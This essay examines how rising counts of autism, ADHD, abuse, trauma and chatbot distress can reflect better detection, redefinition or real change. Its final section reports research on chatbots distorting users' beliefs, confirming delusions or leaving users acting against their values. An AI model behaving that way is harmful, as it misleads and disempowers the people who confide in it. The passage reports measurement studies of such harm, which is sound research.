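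King and Bearman avoided some of this uncertainty by following individual records in California, and they attributed 26.4% of the growth in the autism caseload to diagnostic change. According to *Autism prevalence and the limits of diagnostic expansion*, they counted both *diagnostic accretion*, in which a person diagnosed with intellectual disability also receives an autism diagnosis, and *diagnostic substitution*, in which autism replaces the earlier diagnosis. People were more likely to acquire an autism diagnosis in years when the diagnostic manual or California's guidelines changed, which suggests that the new rules caused some of the relabelling.

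The design assumes that the label changed while the person stayed much the same. That is plausible for a condition present from early life, but the criterion may not have changed every time. A clinician who adds autism to a record may be applying a wider definition, or may have noticed something an earlier colleague missed. The design also relies on an earlier diagnosis for comparison, so it misses children with mild difficulties who would have received no diagnosis under the old rules and whose first diagnosis was autism. The 26.4% therefore mixes redefinition with better detection and leaves out some redefinition. The remaining 73.6% is not an estimate of how much autism itself increased.

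Danish researchers can study the country's whole population because every resident has a personal number that links the national registers, as *Temporal changes in sex‐ and age‐specific incidence profiles of mental disorders* describes. New autism diagnoses in Denmark rose from 9.0 to 38.6 per 100,000 people a year between 1995 and 2010, according to a study summarized in *Unveiling autism spectrum disorder in South East Asia*. The rise was steepest among females, adolescents, adults and people with diagnoses such as Asperger's syndrome. This pattern is consistent with both better detection in neglected groups and a broader definition that includes milder cases.

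Hansen and colleagues estimate that changes in reporting practices explain about 60% of the Danish increase. Such a change can be redefinition, as when doctors adopt new criteria, or better detection, as when a register starts to include outpatients. Denmark made both kinds of change in the mid-1990s, so the 60% can't be attributed to redefinition alone.

This type of analysis assumes that diagnoses would have followed a predictable course if the rules had stayed the same. It works best for changes with a known date. If doctors slowly become more willing to diagnose autism under the same rules, the effect is included in the unexplained 40%, along with any real increase. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* argues that indirect signs point to such a drift but accepts that it is hard to demonstrate directly. Coding the same records under both the old and new practice would help,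 and official statisticians do something similar when they revise a classification.

### England's review of autism and ADHD

The most recent large review of this question, chaired by the psychologist Peter Fonagy for the British government, covers mental health conditions, autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in England. Its interim report, *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026), separates the number of people who meet the criteria for a condition from the number with a recorded diagnosis. Surveys that assessed adults directly found autism in 1.0% of them in 2007, 0.7% in 2014 and 0.9% in 2023 to 2024. Meanwhile, new autism diagnoses in general practice records rose from 12 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 80 in 2017.

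These figures make it unlikely that a large rise in autism itself explains the increase in diagnoses, but they cannot show whether doctors caught up with cases they had been missing or lowered their threshold. Answering that would require data on how severe the newly diagnosed cases were. According to the interim report, reliable national data on severity are lacking for both conditions, so for ADHD it is not yet possible to tell whether thresholds have changed significantly.

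The share of children who receive medication after an ADHD diagnosis has roughly halved since the pandemic. This may be an indirect sign that newly diagnosed children have milder difficulties than before, but doctors and families may also have become more reluctant to use medicines.

The final report appeared on 9 October 2026. According to Qazinform's *England urged to rethink mental health, ADHD and autism support* (2026), recorded autism among children aged 6 to 11 rose from 0.24% in 2000 to 4.58% in 2025. *England review calls for tougher rules on private assessments* (2026) reports that the recorded rate for ages 6 to 17 is now above 4%, while studies suggest the true rate is 1% to 2%.

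This comparison is a useful check because, under an unchanged criterion, doctors can at most find everyone who meets it. If 2% of children are autistic by the surveys' standard and 4% have a diagnosis, better detection by that standard can account for at most half of the diagnoses. Doctors may be using a wider criterion or making mistakes, or the surveys may be wrong. Some of the data behind the estimates are nearly ten years old, and the surveys may apply a stricter standard than the official criteria.

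Hits Radio's *ADHD and autism review finds risk of overdiagnosis* quotes the reviewers as saying that they "cannot conclude that overdiagnosis is occurring at scale", although they warn of an increased risk of it. Storey's *Generation of children risk being damaged by over-diagnosis of autism and ADHD* quotes Simon Wessely, one of the vice-chairs, describing a move from underdiagnosis to "a kind of tipping point". Commenting earlier on the interim findings, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim report on rise in conditions such as ADHD*, Amanda Roestorf, research director of the charity Autistica, instead attributed the rise largely to better awareness and identification. Her explanation is easiest to defend for groups whose recorded rates are still below the survey estimates. For younger children, she would also have to show that the estimates are too low.

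Some evidence supports her. According to Qazinform, the final report stresses that people now coming forward are no less impaired than those identified in the past. That counts against the idea that the threshold has fallen, since a lower threshold would normally bring in milder cases. The executive summary of the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) also explains that a diagnosis depends on the severity, persistence and effects of a person's traits as well as their presence.

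But newly diagnosed people may be as impaired as those diagnosed earlier for a different reason, so equal impairment does not show that doctors are finding more of the same condition. *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010* finds that recently diagnosed adults in the United Kingdom and Sweden have more previous mental health diagnoses, chronic fatigue and headaches than those diagnosed earlier. Someone with mild autistic traits and severe depression can be as impaired as someone with marked autism alone. An overseer who compares an AI's old and new reports faces the same problem, because the newly reported people may be just as badly off, but for a different reason from the one the AI gives.

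### What later outcomes can establish

Both kinds of overdiagnosis leave people with a diagnosis that does them more harm than good, so the main way to check for either is to track what later happens to the people who count as ill only because of the new test or definition. Averages over all patients can mislead. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with a disease die, and doctors then widen the definition to include another 100 people, of whom 2 die. The death rate among patients falls from 20% to 11%, although nobody has lived any longer.

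Earlier detection can create a similar illusion, known as *lead-time bias*. A man whose cancer is diagnosed from symptoms at 67 and who dies at 70 survives three years after diagnosis. If screening had found the same cancer at 60 and he had still died at 70, he would have survived ten. Screening also tends to find slow-growing tumours, because they spend longer in the body without causing symptoms, and these tumours have a better outlook anyway. The safer measure is deaths in the whole population, diagnosed or not, as in the Korean data.

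Comparing places can help, as can comparing years. Brodersen and colleagues write that general practitioners who order many blood tests for prostate cancer have many more patients with the diagnosis than those who order few, but death rates are the same in both groups of practices.

A bad outcome among the new cases does not always show that the diagnosis was right. Patients who have chronic obstructive pulmonary disease only by the fixed ratio appear to die more often of heart and circulatory disease. Bandovas and colleagues suggest that doctors may be mistaking heart disease for a mild lung condition. These patients were ill, but the new definition may have led to the wrong diagnosis.

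A bad outcome after a diagnosis does not show that the diagnosis caused it. England's review found that children with an autism or ADHD diagnosis were about four times as likely as other children to be out of education, employment or training between the ages of 16 and 24. The diagnosis may have held some of them back, but children who receive one usually have more difficulties to begin with. Separating these two explanations would require comparing them with similar children who had no diagnosis.

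Treatment removes evidence of what would have happened without it, as does an AI's intervention in someone's choices. Brodersen and colleagues call for trials of watchful waiting, in which doctors monitor very early or ambiguous abnormalities instead of treating them at once. An overseer could try watchful waiting with an AI's mildest new reports, but could not ethically leave people in serious distress without help.

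Outcomes are also harder to use as evidence of harm than of cancer. A death certificate does not depend on whether the person had a thyroid scan, but people's accounts of their lives can depend on what others have told them. Tikkinen and colleagues warn that people with manageable variations of normal life may come to see themselves as sick. If an AI tells the clerk that his colleagues are harming him and he reports a month later that he is unhappy at work, the AI may have predicted his unhappiness or helped to cause it.

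## Psychology's widening concepts of abuse, trauma and bullying

Psychologists, teachers, journalists and families have all changed how they use words like "bullying" and "trauma", and language models learn from what they write. No committee controls this everyday usage, and it has no dated editions as diagnostic manuals do.

Haslam (2016), in *Concept Creep*, described how psychology's concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice had broadened. Vertical creep extends a concept to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case.

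*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (2021) uses bullying to illustrate horizontal and vertical creep. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. Horizontal creep then extended it to aggression among adults at work, online intimidation, and shunning. Vertical creep extended it to acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or targeted someone of equal or greater power.

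The broadest current usage of "bullying" covers colleagues who leave a clerk out of lunch. The 1970s definition would not have covered them, because the clerk is an adult, his colleagues are polite, and they may not have meant to exclude him.

The concept of bullying can widen without the concept of harm widening too. A psychologist in 1975 might have agreed that shunning hurts a child but called it "rejection". If a later psychologist calls it "bullying", the same harm has moved from one category to another. An AI that reports bullying separately will then report more of it, although its total for harm should stay the same.

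Haslam suggests several causes for concept creep, including a growing cultural concern with vulnerability and risk. He also suggests that as violence and adversity became rarer in the West, people extended their concepts to less severe threats, much as the students in the dot experiments began to call purplish dots blue.

### How researchers measure the breadth of a word

Because researchers can't ask the psychologists of the 1970s to judge today's cases, they study what those psychologists wrote. Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, analysed 825,628 abstracts of psychology papers from 1970 to 2017. They compared these with about 254,000 texts from outside academic journals, such as fiction and newspapers.

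Their method assumes that the company a word keeps reveals its meaning. A computer program represents each word as a list of numbers, called a *vector*, so that words used in similar surroundings get similar vectors. For each decade, Vylomova and Haslam sampled up to 50 sentences that mentioned a concept and averaged the vectors of the words near it. They then measured how similar the sentences were to one another. The less similar they are, the broader the concept:

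breadth = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of sentences

Suppose three sentences about bullying all describe playground fights, and their pairwise similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The breadth is 0.3. If a sentence about a manager who ignores an employee replaces one of them, the similarities might become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and the breadth would rise to 0.5.

Vylomova and Haslam conclude that "addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" have broadened in psychology since the 1990s, while "trauma" and "prejudice" have hardly changed in breadth. Their results for each decade are less tidy:

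| Word | Breadth in psychology abstracts | Associations that grew stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction | gradually broader since the 1970s | gaming, the internet, smartphones |
| Bullying | broader in the 2000s, then narrower | workplaces, online behaviour |
| Harassment | broader in the 1990s, then stable | online behaviour |
| Trauma | already broad, little change | psychological injury |
| Prejudice | little change, narrower in the 2010s | anti-gay attitudes, subtle insults |

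The changes were weaker outside psychology. In the general texts, "addiction" remained closely tied to drugs, and the breadth of "bullying" did not change significantly.

Measuring vertical creep requires estimating how severe the events a word refers to are. Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, propose two measures of intensity and apply them to "mental health" and "mental illness". The first uses American volunteers' ratings of thousands of words on a scale from calm to agitated. If the words that appear near "mental illness" in later years have calmer ratings, the concept may have become milder. The second counts how often writers put an adjective such as "severe" or "devastating" before the term. If they do so more often over time, the term on its own may have lost some of its force.

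Both measures can mislead. Writers may use "severe mental illness" more often because hospitals have started treating severe cases separately, rather than because "mental illness" now sounds mild. The ratings also covered only about half of the neighbouring words in the general texts, compared with about 84% in the psychology abstracts. Baes and colleagues describe earlier findings on vertical creep in anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma as mixed. The evidence from texts is therefore better for horizontal than for vertical creep.

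### Why word usage cannot separate detection from redefinition

The words that appear around a term can change for at least four reasons, all of which could apply to "bullying". Psychologists may have learned that shunning makes children as miserable as hitting does, and extended the term because they had always meant it for behaviour with that effect. That would be better detection. Or they may have already known how shunning affects children and decided to count lesser harms, which would be redefinition. New forms of bullying may have become possible, such as bullying by text message. Researchers may also have found funding to study offices as well as schools.

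All four would produce more varied sentences and a higher breadth score. The score can also fall while the definition stays just as wide. For example, if most researchers turn to online bullying, their abstracts will become more alike. This may be partly why "bullying" appeared to narrow in the 2010s, when its association with online behaviour was still growing.

Asking people to judge fixed cases gives better evidence about their criteria. McGrath and Haslam, in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, wrote short descriptions of situations that might be examples of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice or trauma. They kept 40 and asked people to rate from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that each was an example of the concept. In their first study, of 350 Americans, people who defined one concept broadly tended to define the others broadly too, with correlations between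 0.29 and 0.47.

Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in the ratings cannot come from differences in what people have witnessed. But the descriptions are only 30 to 50 words long, so one reader may rate a case higher because she imagines the victim felt worse, and another because he counts milder suffering as trauma. The scale is also too new to show how people would have answered in the 1970s.

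McGrath and Haslam expected older people to have narrower concepts of harm, because they grew up when those concepts covered less. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* reports that studies found no link between age and how broad people's concepts were. Women, political liberals, and people who were more empathic or more prone to negative emotions tended to have broader concepts. So if concepts have widened since the 1970s, people who were already adults then may have widened theirs too.

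*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* also describes a meta-analysis that comes closest to a clean test of vertical creep. It combined the results of many studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American diagnostic manual. The people's symptoms were the same each time, so any change in the number of diagnoses had to come from the criteria. Between the 1980 and 2013 editions, the criteria did not loosen in general, but they did for some conditions, including autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and some eating disorders.

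This is strong evidence against the idea that psychiatry has lowered all its written thresholds. It cannot show whether clinicians apply the same written rules more generously than before, which may have happened with autism. It also leaves out horizontal creep, such as the addition of new disorders to the manual.

An AI trained on recent text could pick up these changes in usage without anyone intending it. "Bullying" would appear near "workplace" and "online" more often in its training data than in older text, so the model might begin to apply the word to cases like the clerk's without learning anything new about how exclusion affects people.

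### Overlooked maltreatment or lower thresholds

McGrath and Haslam describe two popular explanations for the growing concern with harm. One, often associated with the political left, is that societies are noticing mistreatment they used to ignore or tolerate. The other, often associated with the right, is that people have become oversensitive and see themselves as victims. The first explanation is better detection of harm, and the second is mainly redefinition.

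Haslam worries that broad concepts of harm could make people oversensitive to minor harms, trivialize severe ones and restrict what people feel able to express. They could also encourage people to divide the world into victims and villains. But he accepts that broad concepts can draw attention to real suffering. Treating serious neglect as a form of child abuse, for example, makes it a problem others have to deal with.

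Cascardi and Brown (2016) put more weight on this benefit. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) cites them for the point that broader concepts let people recognize suffering and maltreatment they had overlooked. Carmita Wood, for example, was harmed before there was a term for sexual harassment, and people in her position have an interest in a concept that covers their case.

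The two sides could both be right about different cases, so it helps to examine one extension of a concept at a time. For example, a narrow concept of child abuse covers beatings but not insults. If insults have equally bad effects, anyone who cares about those effects should want the concept to include both. In *Comparative relationships between physical and verbal abuse of children*, Bellis, Hughes and colleagues (2025) looked at how adults who had experienced each kind of abuse were faring.

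Bellis and colleagues combined seven surveys of 20,687 adults in England and Wales, carried out between 2012 and 2024. Participants reported whether they had experienced physical or verbal abuse before age 18. They also answered seven questions about the previous two weeks, such as how often they had felt relaxed, useful or close to other people. The researchers classed someone as having low well-being if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average for their survey.

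The results below adjust for age, sex, ethnicity, local deprivation and survey, and for sexual abuse and domestic violence in childhood. The odds are the share of people with low well-being divided by the share without it.

| Abuse reported in childhood | Adults with low well-being | Adults who rarely or never felt close to others | Odds of low well-being, compared with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
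| Neither | 16.0% | 7.7% | 1 |
| Physical only | 22.4% | 9.9% | 1.52 |
| Verbal only | 23.8% | 13.6% | 1.64 |
| Both | 29.1% | 18.2% | 2.15 |

The difference between physical and verbal abuse is too small to show that either is worse for well-being overall. This matters for concept creep because anyone who calls physical abuse harmful for its lasting effects has about as much evidence here for calling verbal abuse harmful. If the criterion is lasting damage, extending "abuse" to insults would then be better detection of harm, even though it changes the word's definition.

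The study supports horizontal creep in this case but leaves open whether lowering the threshold within verbal abuse (vertical creep) is justified, because it did not measure how severe or frequent the abuse was. A few children whose parents humiliated them daily could account for most of the association, while an occasional harsh remark might do no lasting damage. Bellis and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which adults who had suffered severe verbal abuse were more than three times as likely to have clinical levels of depression and anxiety as those with milder abuse or none.

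The surveys also cannot prove that the abuse caused the low well-being. Unhappy adults may remember more insults, or interpret their memories more negatively. Families in which parents insult their children may also differ from other families in ways the surveys did not measure. The same doubts apply to physical abuse, though a beating may be easier to remember and harder to reinterpret than an insult.

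Reported physical abuse fell from about 20% among people born between 1950 and 1979 to 10% among those born in 2000 or later. Verbal abuse rose from 11.9% among people born before 1950 to 20.5% among those born in the 1970s, and stayed near that level. Bellis and colleagues suggest that some parents may have replaced hitting with shouting as attitudes to physical punishment changed, but say this needs further study.

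Concept creep could also explain the rise in verbal abuse if younger people count milder remarks as abuse. But if thresholds had fallen for all kinds of abuse, reports of physical abuse should have risen too, unless real violence fell fast enough to hide the increase. All the participants answered within the same 12 years, so the oldest had as much opportunity as the youngest to adopt today's broader concepts. If age is unrelated to concept breadth in Britain, as it was in the studies of individual differences, creep is unlikely to explain much of the gap between generations.

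A third explanation is that older people have forgotten more, but this too should have affected reports of both kinds of abuse. A real increase in verbal abuse therefore looks plausible, though the surveys included only 716 people born in 2000 or later.

How researchers recruited and questioned participants may have affected the results as much as when the participants were born. In the one survey conducted entirely online, 37.9% of participants reported verbal abuse, compared with 16.0% to 22.9% in the other six. People may disclose more online than to an interviewer in person, or those who join online panels may have had harder childhoods. An AI that moves from reading case notes to chatting with people privately could record a similar jump even if neither its criterion for harm nor its understanding of harm had changed.

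### When a label changes the people it describes

A wider label might also create some of the harm it describes. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people, unlike quarks, react to how they are classified. Someone diagnosed with a disorder may start to see her past differently, join a group for people with the same diagnosis and behave more as the description leads her to expect. Experts who study people like her then find new features and revise the description. Hacking called this a *looping effect*.

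The psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews applied a similar idea to mental health campaigns in 2023. Their *prevalence inflation hypothesis* proposes that these campaigns contribute to the rise in reported mental health problems. Campaigns help some people recognize and report serious symptoms they would otherwise have hidden. They also lead others to interpret milder distress as a disorder, which can change how they see themselves and behave. A student who decides that her nerves before presentations are an anxiety disorder may begin to avoid presentations, and avoidance tends to make anxiety worse. The rise in reported problems then seems to justify more campaigns.

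The hypothesis combines better detection, redefinition and new harm in one process. Suppose a campaign at a university raises the number of students who report an anxiety disorder from 100 to 160. Of the extra 60, perhaps 20 already had a disorder and now have a name for it. Another 25 are as nervous as before but now call it a disorder. The remaining 15 have stopped attending seminars because of the label, and now meet the university's original criterion for a disorder. A survey after the campaign would count all 60 alike.

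Foulkes and Andrews presented this as a hypothesis for others to test. A good test would run the campaign at randomly chosen universities and measure something that does not depend on how students label their feelings, such as missed seminars. If absences rose only where the campaign ran, the campaign probably did some harm.

In *Does broadening one's concept of trauma undermine resilience?* (2020), Payton Jones and Richard McNally randomly assigned participants to tasks that encouraged either a narrow concept of trauma, limited to extreme events such as rape and warfare, or a broad one that included almost any event that causes emotional distress. Everyone then watched a short film clip that showed a mutilated corpse.

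*Does broadening one's concept of trauma undermine resilience?* found that people with broader beliefs about trauma reported more intense negative emotions after watching a film clip, and were more likely to regard watching it as a personal trauma. The second result could reflect redefinition alone, because someone who applies the word "trauma" to more events will apply it to more film clips. The stronger emotions are better evidence that a broad concept can do harm.

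Even that evidence is limited, because people's beliefs about trauma depend partly on their personalities and experiences, as well as on a brief experimental task. People with broad concepts of harm also tend to be more prone to negative emotions, so temperament could explain both their beliefs and their reactions to the clip. Only a difference between the randomly assigned groups would rule this out. A clip is also far milder than most events people call traumatic, so the experiment cannot show how a broad concept affects someone after an assault or a car crash.

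Later experiments tested what changes people's concept of trauma. In *Exposure to descriptions of traumatic events narrows one's concept of trauma*, Jones, Levari and colleagues (2022) had two groups of American adults, 276 and 267 people, classify descriptions of events one after another. They found that reading about traumatic events narrowed people's concept of trauma. This fits the dot experiments, in which students became stricter about what counted as blue when blue dots became more common.

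The result complicates the idea that constant talk of trauma makes people see it everywhere. Talk of torture and rape may make a rude email look less like trauma. Campaigns that present mild events as typical examples could have the opposite effect. But these experiments measured how people classify events, not whether a broader concept leaves them worse off.

A broad concept may also reduce harm by encouraging people to get help. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes research in which people with more inclusive concepts of mental illness had more favourable attitudes to seeking help. Asian Americans in the study tended to have narrower concepts than White Americans, which partly explained their less favourable attitudes. Favourable attitudes may not lead people to see a doctor, and some visits lead to unnecessary treatment. Still, any estimate of a label's overall effect has to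 include the people it helps as well as those it makes worse.

If a label makes people worse off, the additional harm is real. An AI that tells thousands of users they have been traumatized could correctly detect more distress the following year, without changing its criterion, because it had caused some of that distress.

### Has "safety" widened as well?

The standards that developers set for AI are subject to the same process. Fearnley and Habli argue that the concept of "safety", as applied to AI, has crept in both directions. They start from safety science, the engineering discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment, in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Engineers have traditionally been most concerned with direct and often physical damage, though they also consider severe psychological injury.

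According to Fearnley and Habli, horizontal creep has added systemic injustices, which affect whole communities, and speculative risks to human existence. Vertical creep has added milder harms, such as harm to mental well-being. They attribute much of this to the technology, since AI systems can hold open-ended conversations and tailor their output to a person's biases and emotional vulnerabilities. They argue that the expansion has benefits and drawbacks, and do not say whether it is progress overall.

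The three additions seem to differ in how far they change the original definition. Human extinction would harm human health, so including it depends more on new beliefs about what AI might do than on a new idea of harm. An unfair hiring system may injure nobody and damage no property, so including it adds a new kind of harm. Mental well-being is harder to classify. A chatbot that drives a user to a breakdown is unsafe under the original definition, but one that leaves a user slightly lonelier is unsafe only if engineers lower the threshold for harm.

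The contrast may also partly reflect different people using the word. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they compare general safety with AI safety, as well as earlier usage with later. People who study AI may have brought a broader concept from ethics or social science, while engineers who certify brakes still use the narrower one. A developer who tells an AI to flag "unsafe" conversations could therefore get very different totals depending on whose writing the AI learned the word from.

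## Measurements of distress and harm in chatbot conversations

Companies and researchers now publish figures on how many chatbot conversations show signs of distress, and those figures depend heavily on how distress is defined. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations and found that 0.21% concerned mental health under one definition and 4.90% under the other.

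### Two definitions of a mental health conversation

The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection that researchers built by giving people access to the models behind ChatGPT. A language model scored each conversation 0, 1 or 2 on four scales: how central mental health was, how much the user was seeking help, how much clinical language it contained, and how severe the distress was.

The conservative definition required a real, identifiable person who was explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem. The expansive definition required only a score of 1 on the first scale, meaning mental health came up at least in passing. A student who wants an essay on the history of antidepressants could meet the expansive definition but not the conservative one.

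The classifier found 1,317 mental health conversations under the conservative definition and 30,394 under the expansive one. Both counts used the same conversations and the same classifier, so neither worse lives nor better detection can explain the difference. A company that switched from the conservative definition to the expansive one between two annual reports would report a 23-fold rise in mental health conversations even if nothing had changed for its users.

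About 29,000 conversations met only the expansive definition. If McBain and colleagues had loosened the conservative definition just enough to include one in 22 of these, the number of conversations meeting it would have doubled.

The classifier also makes mistakes. Two reviewers independently labelled 370 conversations as related to mental health or not, and a third settled the 22 they disagreed on. By these labels, the classifier flagged 87% of the mental health conversations and correctly left 95% of the others unflagged. About a third of the conversations it flagged were not about mental health.

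These error rates do not seem to apply to either definition. They imply that the classifier flagged about 50 of the 370 conversations, or 14%, which is nearly three times the share that met the expansive definition in the full collection. If the classifier had wrongly flagged 5% of all unrelated conversations, it would have produced about 31,000 false alarms, more than the number of conversations that met the expansive definition. The reviewers' yes-or-no label may have corresponded to a different cut-off, or their sample may have contained an unusually high share of mental health conversations. The 23-fold difference still shows how much the choice of definition changed this classifier's output, but neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often people discuss mental health with ChatGPT.

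McBain and colleagues recommend reporting three groups of conversations separately: crises, requests for help in clinical terms, and broader talk about feelings and relationships. If the total rose from 5,000 to 8,000 while crises stayed at 100, the overseer would know to look for the cause in the milder groups.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has data on far more conversations than any public collection contains. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these estimates:

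| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of messages is lower than the share of users because someone in crisis also sends messages about other things. For suicide, the two columns also use different definitions, so readers cannot convert one figure into the other. The figure for users covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

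OpenAI warned that its estimates may change materially as it refines its *taxonomies*, the detailed guides that describe sensitive conversations and how ChatGPT should respond to them. It said the estimates may also change as its measurement methods mature or its users' behavior changes, and that later figures may not be comparable with these. If it reported next year that 0.30% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, readers could not conclude that the risk had doubled.

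Better detection could even lower the figures, because false alarms can make up much of the count when a condition is rare. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users will report about 1,630 people. Halving its false alarms would lower the count to about 1,130. Unless the company had already corrected for false alarms, its published rate would fall by almost a third, even though its definition and its users had not changed.

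News reports have since turned the percentages into numbers of people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied 0.15% by 900 million weekly users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. A month later OpenAI reported over one billion weekly users. At the same rate, the number of people apparently at risk would rise by 150,000, to 1.5 million, without any new measurement of distress.

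The same NPR report also gives a reason to take such figures seriously. It describes Sophie Rottenberg, who confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her parents and closest friend did not know how badly she was suffering, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. A conversation can contain evidence of suffering that nobody else has seen, and a system that recognized it would be detecting harm by almost any definition.

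### Scores for ChatGPT's replies

Alongside the estimates, OpenAI released test scores for ChatGPT before and after an update intended to improve its replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies that did not break the company's policies, as judged by an AI:

| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507* | 0.976 |
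| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 0.273* | 0.926 |
| Self-harm: user's intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The asterisks mark tests that OpenAI wrote after the August model was launched and then ran on that model. Both scores in each row therefore come from the same test, so a change of criterion cannot explain the improvement.

A change of criterion explains why the August model scored as low as 0.273. When OpenAI launched the model, the standard tests covered suicide and self-harm but not psychosis, mania or emotional reliance. The model was no worse in October than in August, but OpenAI had extended its tests to new kinds of failure, much as psychologists extended "bullying" to new kinds of behaviour.

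The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two equally good models each mishandled a random 10% of conversations, then on a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%. Some of the gain from 0.273 to 0.926 may have come from this way of selecting cases. OpenAI says the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

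OpenAI's other comparisons showed smaller improvements. On the test for delusions, psychosis and mania, the share of bad replies fell by about 90%. In recent real conversations about such problems, OpenAI estimated that replies that did not fully follow its guides fell by 65%. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the newer model than from GPT-4o. These results don't contradict one another, because the comparisons used different conversations and partly different models. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and such disagreements are hard to interpret, as the comparison of AI judges with clinicians showed.

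None of these scores measures how many users are in distress. ChatGPT could reply perfectly to everyone with signs of psychosis while the share of such users stayed at 0.07%.

OpenAI's later publications do not provide a second measurement to compare with the 2025 estimates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests with long simulated conversations but gave no new rates of distress. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a test that covers everyday worries as well as the emergencies that earlier tests emphasized. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, 28.3% of the test's 1,215 artificial conversations are emergencies. The test's designers chose that share, and they warn that the mix of topics does not match real use.

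Two other recent sets of figures also measure something other than users' distress. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) describes the company's first report on teenagers, whose headline figures are about time spent using ChatGPT. An overseer could not tell from any of these figures whether distress among ChatGPT's users had changed since 2025.

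### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

A study from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tracks a measure of possible harm over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might leave people less in charge of their own lives. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

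In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature. Or she might keep her own view but let the AI write her public comment, which might misstate her position.

A transcript rarely shows a user's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this with a visit to the doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes her understanding of her illness. The potential is always there, but the patient is actually disempowered only if the doctor acts against what she considers her interest. The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

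One study analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For distorted beliefs, it counted as mild if the chatbot let a small factual error pass, and severe if it confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Users showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these last two figures are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

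Rates also varied by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. If more people ask Claude about their relationships, the overall rate will rise even if Claude treats every subject as before.

The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model can rate a "mild" conversation as "moderate" and still meet it. That mistake adds a case to any count that combines moderate and severe conversations.

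The classifier's designers wanted it to flag users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it sometimes also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues noticed this only when they examined groups of flagged conversations, because a total would have counted both kinds of user alike.

### Why the rate rose during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied earlier periods using conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

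Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification system and instructions to the whole period, so a looser definition or a more sensitive classifier cannot explain why later conversations scored higher. Published figures on distress seldom allow readers to rule out both explanations. Rescoring old records in this way is also a useful general test for such changes in measurement.

A fixed classifier holds the criterion steady, but a trend could still reflect changes in the people observed, their circumstances or the share of cases found. Users may have become more vulnerable, although Sharma and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain a clear trend. Users may also have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, just as people may disclose more in an online survey than to an interviewer.

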